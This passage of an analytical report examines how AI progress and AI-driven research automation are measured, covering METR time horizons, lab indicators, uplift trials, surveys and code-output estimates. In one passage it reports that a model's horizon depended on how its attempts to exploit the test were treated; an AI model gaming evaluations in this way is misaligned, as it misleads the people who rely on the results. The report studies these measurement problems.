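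The interval for Mythos Preview lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Both models attempted much the same tasks, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the intervals suggest. But these two results aren't enough to calculate how far the frontier moved between the two models, let alone whether it moved faster than before.

The intervals widen because a model that solves nearly every task leaves few failures for fitting the curve. The point where it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the tasks, so the estimate of that point depends on the few long ones it fails. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. A couple of faulty tasks can therefore change the result by hours. Cheating can also change the result. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily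 on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to exploit the test.

If every estimate of how long a task takes humans were double the true value, all the horizons would double but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found roughly this pattern. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Errors that grow with task length would distort the measured pace. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. Overestimating the human times for the longest tasks would make recent progress look faster than it was, and underestimating them could hide a real acceleration.

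METR can't fix this simply by adding longer tasks. According to a reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the existing figures for how long people take on the tasks required several researcher-years of work and are incomplete. The reply predicts that the effort will grow exponentially with task length while the results become less meaningful, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained.

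### The November 2026 update

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human completion times for METR's new tasks are mostly estimates.

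That doubling time is close to the figures from the start of the year. If it is right, progress on checkable tasks has kept the faster pace it reached in 2024, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not begun by November, and there is no clear sign of a second acceleration. But a doubling time is an average over a long period, so it would be slow to show a change from the last few months.

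METR's update also covers tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations that its own researchers could use. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation designs have improved somewhat, since METR rated the best ones "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

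Choosing research directions is this sort of work, so whether progress on it has sped up matters a great deal for takeoff. Nobody can tell yet. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress, and an acceleration factor requires at least two rates. METR also has few such tasks, and a person has to grade each answer. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

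### Tuning to the tests

Developers can raise a model's score without cheating and without improving the model much at anything else. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, METR's data included only 14 tasks of that length, whose topics were public. A company that trained its models on similar problems could have raised their horizons considerably, perhaps without meaning to.

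Tuning of this kind would produce false evidence of acceleration only if it increased over time. That is plausible, since companies have put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics. The obvious check is to test models on work that nobody trained them for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead the ECI. A high ECI score therefore doesn't guarantee good work, although a single test can't show whether such work is improving faster or slower than the ECI.

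*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the rates of improvement. It also compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that others extrapolated from index scores. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its employees' tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the companies' horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

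A gap of that size is a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when AI will replace particular workers. A constant gap wouldn't affect estimates of whether progress has sped up, just as doubling every human completion time wouldn't. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which is a bigger problem. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation. Four months is a short period, and employees may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. But if a longer series confirms the finding, much of the measured acceleration would be specific to tests with checkable answers.

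### Where the old trend ends

The same scores can give very different acceleration factors, depending on where the analyst decides the old trend ended. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 is an example. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models on its index had risen along a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line. Anthropic then fitted one line to the models before a breakpoint and another to the models after it, and tried more than one breakpoint.

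| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint by a single model, or about two and a half months, more than doubles the ratio. The slope before the break hardly changes, because it is estimated from many models over a long period, but the slope after it is estimated from very little data. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Over two months, a one-point error in a score changes the slope by 6 points a year, compared with 1 point a year over a full year.

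The release date matters just as much. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have been half as steep. The 4.3 figure is nearly useless as an estimate of the pace of progress. The 1.86 figure is better, but it covers only about four and a half months and depends heavily on one model.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The company fitted a new line to the scores of eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and compared both new models with it. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that slope. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above, within the normal error.

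If Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models faster, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too. It wasn't, which fits the simpler explanation that Mythos was a one-time jump from a new and larger family of models. The trend could still have sped up, because Opus 4.7 came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help with research, and a developer may see bigger gains in its largest models first.

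Opus 4.7 did not affect the ratios in the table, however, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the calculation includes only models that set a new record. That rule makes sense if the claim is about the best model available, but here it excluded the observation most useful for distinguishing a new trend from the effect of one large model. A fair test would also plot each model family separately and require several later models to fall on the steeper line.

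### Models that outsiders can't see

By November there were more models to plot, including some unreleased ones. Companies use new models internally first and may never release some of them, so public data can lag behind the frontier. If the lag grows, progress will look slower to outsiders than it is.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He argues that the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's report rule this out, and that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

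The unreleased models seem to rule out a one-time jump with no acceleration after it, but not a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways, such as with only public models or only Opus models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, and took each pair to be versions of the same model. If so, the graph contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

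Adding unreleased models can also make steady progress look like acceleration if the analyst dates them differently from the others. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year and always releases its models three months after finishing them. If the analyst uses release dates for the old models and the completion date for the newest, the last 15 points will appear to have taken nine months instead of a year, and the apparent rate will rise from 15 to 20 points a year. An outsider who sees only release dates can't correct for this, so a company that cites its internal models needs to publish completion dates for the older ones too.

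## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

Progress on a capability index can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research, so anyone who credits AI with the speed-up also needs evidence of how much of the research AI systems do. A few companies hold nearly all of this evidence, and the figures they publish depend heavily on what they choose to count.

### What to count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Ten concern how much of the research AI does, and the other four concern whether people can still oversee it.

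One of the easiest to collect is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

A laboratory that hands work from people to AI systems should spend more on computing relative to salaries, so its capital share should rise. The laboratory can calculate this share from its existing accounts. But the share also rises when a laboratory spends more on chips for experiments and training. If a laboratory spends $4 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80 percent. Tripling the computing budget to train a larger model raises the share to 92 percent, even though people do as much of the research as before.

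Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of where the computing power goes. The key category is internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff. If it grows faster than the computing that serves customers, the company is probably automating its research and not just expanding. Companies track their chips closely but consider the breakdown highly sensitive because rivals could learn a lot from it, though outsiders can make rough estimates from company spending. The ratio of internal inference to customer computing can also change for other reasons. It rises if customers leave, and it falls if the company finds a way to run its research agents on fewer chips.

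A third indicator is how researchers spend their time. Software on their computers would record how many hours they spend writing code or designing experiments, and how many they spend instructing AI systems and checking their output. A large shift towards instructing and checking would be strong evidence of automation. Companies would hold these data, but they would first have to build the software and persuade their staff to accept it. The software would miss thinking that people do away from the screen, and a change in a company's priorities could look like automation.

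The number of researchers is easier to measure. Personnel departments have exact figures, and outsiders can estimate them from LinkedIn. A falling headcount would suggest that AI is replacing researchers, but a rising one wouldn't show the opposite, because as long as some of the work still needs people, AI can make each researcher more valuable and a company may want more of them. Chan and colleagues would also track the spread in researchers' performance, since a widening gap could mean that some people get far more out of AI than others. Research performance is hard to measure, though, and a person can seem unproductive for months before a breakthrough.

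Staff surveys are another of the ten, and they mostly concern productivity. The table covers the remaining five.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Laboratories and outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and the answers can leak into training data |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Whether people still add anything | Whoever runs the trial | The result depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
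| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Gains in efficiency, which AI may have caused | Laboratories, though outsiders can estimate it | It doesn't separate AI's ideas from people's |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether AI drafts, recommends or in effect decides | Staff, through surveys | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
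| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without a person's approval | Laboratories | Practice can differ from the written rules, and approval can be a formality |

Toner and colleagues had made a similar list two months earlier, in the report on the CSET workshop. They divide indicators into measures of general ability, benchmarks for AI research, and signs from inside companies. The last group includes a few that Chan and colleagues don't list. One is the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. Another is the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it sells, because a company that relies on AI for research has a reason to keep its best model to itself. A third is whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, which would suggest that people will remain necessary.

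They also sort benchmarks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next gives some indication of when it will reach the highest. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. This gap is serious because full automation depends on those levels, and evidence about them may appear only shortly before full automation happens.

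The workshop's organisers judged the size and difficulty of the tasks that people delegate to AI to be an especially valuable indicator, but not an especially easy one to collect. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures of this sort.

### A standard list of research tasks

A claim that AI does a quarter of AI research requires a list of the tasks that make up AI research. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. The entry closest to the job of a researcher at an AI lab includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything the researcher does.

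Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. "Running", for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips healthy. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It also rated how far current AI automates each task:

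- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how people work.
- 2: AI assists, and a person does most of the work.
- 3: AI collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction.
- 4: AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.
- 5: AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. A list based on human work may also include tasks that AI systems don't need to do. For example, human researchers write memos to tell colleagues about results, but AI agents might share results in some other way. If AI research eventually looks nothing like human research, the list could miss most of it.

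Both leading laboratories took up the proposal within three months. Anthropic used the 0-to-5 scale to rate its own tasks, and OpenAI used the six groups to sort its agents' output. This is better than each company inventing its own scheme, but their results can't be compared, because Anthropic reported a level of automation and OpenAI reported a breakdown of usage.

### What Anthropic has published

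Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code that Claude writes, which was over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic counts lines that staff merged into production (the code that runs its products and systems) and that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not traced to Claude come from other automatic tools rather than people.

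In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put AI's share of its code contributions in September at over 90 percent, the news site Infobae reported. That is ten points higher than the figure from four months earlier, but the difference shows growth only if both figures count the same thing. The company's leaders had already estimated 90 percent or more by the spring, using a broader count that included scripts and experimental code.

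State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a widely shared post that misreported the figure as 80 percent of the engineers instead of 80 percent of the code.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Here "led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still supervises, so Campbell (2026) sensibly kept the quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

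According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation and placed over 90 percent of the work at level 3 or higher.

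Part of the increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may come from where the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is set. If over 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above and 26 percent was at level 4, then around two thirds was at level 3. When so much work is near the boundary, a modest improvement in the models can move much of it to level 4. The figure could jump again for the same reason. The average level across all tasks would rise more smoothly, and Anthropic could publish it using the same ratings.

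Using Claude as the judge is an obvious concern. A judge that is always a little too generous would raise every month's figure but distort the trend less. Its generosity matters more, however, when many tasks are close to a boundary. The best remedy would be for people to rate a random sample of the same tasks and publish how often they agree with Claude. The task list may also favour recent months because it comes from July's records, which could leave out work that people did in February but had dropped by the summer.

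Anthropic also reports how often Claude succeeds in coding sessions with its staff. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, but again a Claude model judges this.

Two further tests measure what Claude can do rather than how much of the work it does. In the first, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The score is based on running time, so a judge's bias can't affect it. However,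 the size of the gain depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training. The test is good evidence that Claude has become much better at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

The second test measures how well models choose the next step in research. Anthropic looked through real research sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that turned out badly. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, as better 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview as better 64 percent of the time.

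Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these results don't show that Claude has better research judgment than they do. The company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and there the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time overall (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). The second set of moments also provides some evidence that the judge wasn't simply favoring Claude's suggestions, since it would have favored them there too.

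The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more interesting than either number. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. This is among the few published measurements of anything near the top of the CSET ladder. It covers only the next step in an investigation that a person has chosen, and provides little evidence about whether Claude could choose the investigation itself.

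### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's September figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with an agent-workday defined as eight hours of agent running time. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the total workdays of AI agents as research output. But an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to that total. Ten agents that each spend 24 hours on the same problem add 30 workdays, even if only one finds the answer.

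Spending has the same limitation, though it is a good measure of how much researchers use AI. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000. According to OpenAI's November report, the median had reached $2,400 by October. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. The increase may partly reflect a move to more expensive models, which would raise the total even if the agents did no more work. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

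OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six groups. Every group grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest group at the start of the year, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. This understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code may take a hundred thousand lines. Still, if agents were doing much of the planning, its share would probably have grown at least a little.

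The most useful figure from OpenAI is probably the share of tasks its agents complete without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Counting only unaided successes matters because, in the September data, a person had to step in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

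Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate can rise as they learn what agents are good at, even if the models don't improve. Suppose agents did only checks on training runs, where they succeed 79 percent of the time, and complex coding for inference, where they succeed 25 percent of the time. If checks went from 30 to 50 percent of the total, average success would rise from 41 to 52 percent. In OpenAI's data, monitoring was one of the uses that grew most. A change in the mix of tasks probably can't account for a doubling, but a success rate for a fixed mix would be much better evidence.

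OpenAI's September method also left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If agents fail more often in those sessions than in the rest, the published rates are too high.

Some of the less formal evidence is harder to dismiss. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Researchers had no reason to stop asking for help just to improve a published statistic. These declines are convincing evidence that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, a modest part of research.

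### Why a high share need not mean fast progress

In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into production. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. So by the company's account, AI could write most of the code without doubling the speed of research.

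Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the hours that research used to require and does that work instantly. People still need as long as before for the other 10 percent, so research can go at most ten times as fast. If AI instead takes over 90 percent of the tasks, but those tasks accounted for only half of the hours, research can go at most twice as fast. The share of tasks or lines of code done by AI doesn't show which case applies.

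The work that remains may well be the hardest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, from users in many occupations. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. This fits the very small share of planning in OpenAI's data.

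If AI goes from doing 90 percent of the research hours to 99 percent, its share rises by only nine percentage points, but the maximum speedup rises from ten times to a hundred. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that removing the last human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the indicators. So a slowdown in the growth of AI's share doesn't rule out a takeoff.

AI's share can also rise because it does work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Someone who writes 1,000 lines of essential code a week might keep doing so and have an AI system add 9,000 lines of charts and small tools. AI's share would then be 90 percent, but the essential work would take as long as before. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives this as the reason for a guess that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent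 of the code. A reader replying to another post on the same blog called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

Some of the work AI does that people wouldn't otherwise have done is still valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes should be valued by what the company gained from having fewer errors, not as four years of work saved.

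Finally, companies can influence any number that they know the public watches. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding code, but the company as a whole still has reasons to prefer some figures to others. A company can impress investors by giving its agents many small, easy tasks and reporting a high success rate, or, as Chan and colleagues point out, it can understate how much it has automated because it fears regulation. Understating automation would be simple on Epoch AI's scale, where levels 4 and 5 differ by whether a person supervises. A laboratory could have someone click "approve" at the end of every task and report indefinitely that none of its research was autonomous. Records of how long people spent on each approval would expose this.

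## Measuring how much faster AI makes researchers

Uplift is how much more each researcher gets done with AI, which even a reliable figure for AI's share of the research does not show. People have estimated it using randomised trials, surveys, counts of output, and transcripts of sessions with AI agents. The estimates published since 2025 range from below 1 to 13, partly because models have improved, partly because of measurement errors, and partly because the estimates measure different things.

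### One working day, three answers

Suppose a researcher codes for four hours a day and spends another four on everything else, and AI makes coding four times as fast. The same day's work now takes five hours, one of coding and four of other work, so the uplift is 8 / 5 = 1.6. This is Amdahl's law again. If a share p of the working time becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

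Here p is 0.5 and s is 4.

Few people finish the old day's work and go home early, though. If the researcher keeps coding for four hours, they produce four times as much code, and that day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI (16 of coding and 4 of other work). The uplift is then 20 / 8 = 2.5. The tool is the same in both calculations, but this one uses the tasks people choose now instead of the tasks they did before they had AI.

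A laboratory mostly wants to know how much more valuable the day's work has become. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that this figure lies between the other two, provided that people spend their time sensibly. In the example it can't be below 1.6, because the researcher could have kept the old mix of tasks and done 1.6 times as much of everything. It can't be above 2.5, because some of the extra code wasn't worth writing when code took longer to write. If value depends equally on code and other work, the figure is 2.

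The gap between the second and third figures grows as AI gets better at particular tasks. METR (2026) calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it easy, such as making the extra charts and small tools that can increase AI's share of the code. These tasks show large time savings but add little value.

### Randomised trials

A trial can avoid this problem by fixing the tasks first. METR ran the best-known such trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, typically bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then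 decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Earlier experiments had counted lines of code or submissions, which can rise when AI makes the code longer or when people split their work into smaller pieces. Neither could affect this trial's result, because it measured the time developers spent on tasks defined beforehand.

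The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Their estimate afterwards implies an uplift of 1.25, while the measured uplift was 0.84. Expert forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39 percent time saving and machine learning experts predicting 38 percent.

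Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had knowledge of them that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or to later models.

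The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is a result about older models. The gap between the speedup they perceived and the slowdown measured still matters, because it shows that people can use a tool for dozens of hours and be wrong about whether it helps them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. But METR (2026) said in February that it didn't trust these figures.

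The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

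The missing tasks are mostly the ones where developers expected AI to help most, so the estimated speedup is probably too low. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the trial very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Such trials need people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI improves. METR has suggested running shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning everyone the same tasks.

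### Asking people

Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one on a model it hasn't released. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need as a replacement, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. We would expect speed to increase more than value if people were spending some of their time on "Cadillac tasks", which are less valuable tasks they take on because AI makes them quick.

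METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, looking back, and 2.5 for March 2027, looking ahead. The 2025 figure is in tension with METR's trial, which measured a slowdown around that time, although among a different group of people.

METR lists several reasons to doubt the survey answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between how much faster people felt and how much faster they worked. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

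Anthropic's poll is more relevant to a claim about takeoff because it covers people who build frontier models. In March 2026, the company asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

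In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up on each and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* mainly objects that outsiders can't tell what "4 times" means, because Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. Taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research finds this very unlikely and guesses that the real figure is about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

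METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would inflate the result. Anthropic seems to have tried to prevent this by asking about projects they would have worked on regardless, but respondents may not have followed that wording. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers. Publishing the exact question would also help, and would take Anthropic little effort.

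### Reading transcripts

Coding agents keep transcripts of their sessions, so researchers can estimate uplift without asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. An AI model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work by hand. METR estimated the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by hand by the time spent with AI gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

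METR treats these estimates as soft upper limits on uplift. The transcripts leave out everything people did without the agent. They also include work that nobody would have done by hand. For one employee, such work made up about 47 percent of the estimated time in a small sample. When checked against 34 human estimates, the AI judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high.

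The person with the largest time saving usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly had one. METR assigned tasks one at a time in its trials, so the trials may have missed gains from running several agents at once. But the extra tasks people give to a second or third agent may be less valuable.

Outsiders can do something similar with published code. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours by hand on 2 percent of their working days. A year later, the share was 8 percent. Nobody could do that much in a day without help, so this is a sign that AI is contributing. It doesn't measure how much AI sped up the engineers, because without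 AI they would have built less or built something else.

The table converts the main results into uplift.

| Method | People | Estimated uplift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 0.84 | Small for these tasks, but the models are obsolete |
| Trial, from August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | 1.22 (returning), 1.04 (new) | Too low |
| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 in value, 3 in speed | Probably too high |
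| Poll, March 2026 | 130 Anthropic researchers and colleagues | 4 | Too high |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 | Too high |

No method gives a good estimate of the uplift at a frontier laboratory. The trials underestimate it and the other methods overestimate it, so a factor between about 1.2 and 4 would be consistent with all of them for early 2026. That range is too wide to support many conclusions.

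### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's count of the code its engineers merge doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Output had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By one account, it was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

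In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold rise would imply for researchers if the new code were as good as the old. His derivation uses three quantities:

- The coding share, β, is the fraction of their time that researchers spent coding before AI.
- The coding speed-up, g, is how many times as much code they now produce per hour of coding.
- The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how readily code can take the place of other work, such as thinking, planning and writing. At 0 the two are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. At high values they are like butter and margarine, and either will do.

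In the simplest case σ is 1. The value of research is then

value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

and it pays researchers to keep dividing their time as they did before. If they code for as many hours as they used to and produce 8 times as much, the coding speed-up must be 8. Assume that AI gives no help with the other work, so its amount stays the same. The value of the research then rises by a factor of 8^β. With a coding share of one half, that is √8, or about 2.8. With a share of 0.3, it is about 1.9.

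For other values of σ, the formula for uplift, U, is

U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 / (σ − 1))

We know that total code grew by a factor of M, here 8, but we don't know g. Kwa relates the two with the equation M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1). Solving the two equations together for a coding share of one half gives these results.

| σ | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
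| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Surprisingly, the uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work. If code can't replace other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they can produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. That frees plenty of time for the rest of the job. If code replaces other work easily, they spend nearly the whole day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel when code output grows about 7.4-fold (e²), which happens to be close to 8.

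So σ, which nobody knows, hardly matters here, but the coding share matters a lot. Kwa set that share at one half because this was roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. Anthropic could determine the actual share from old calendars and work records.

### Verbose code and wasted code

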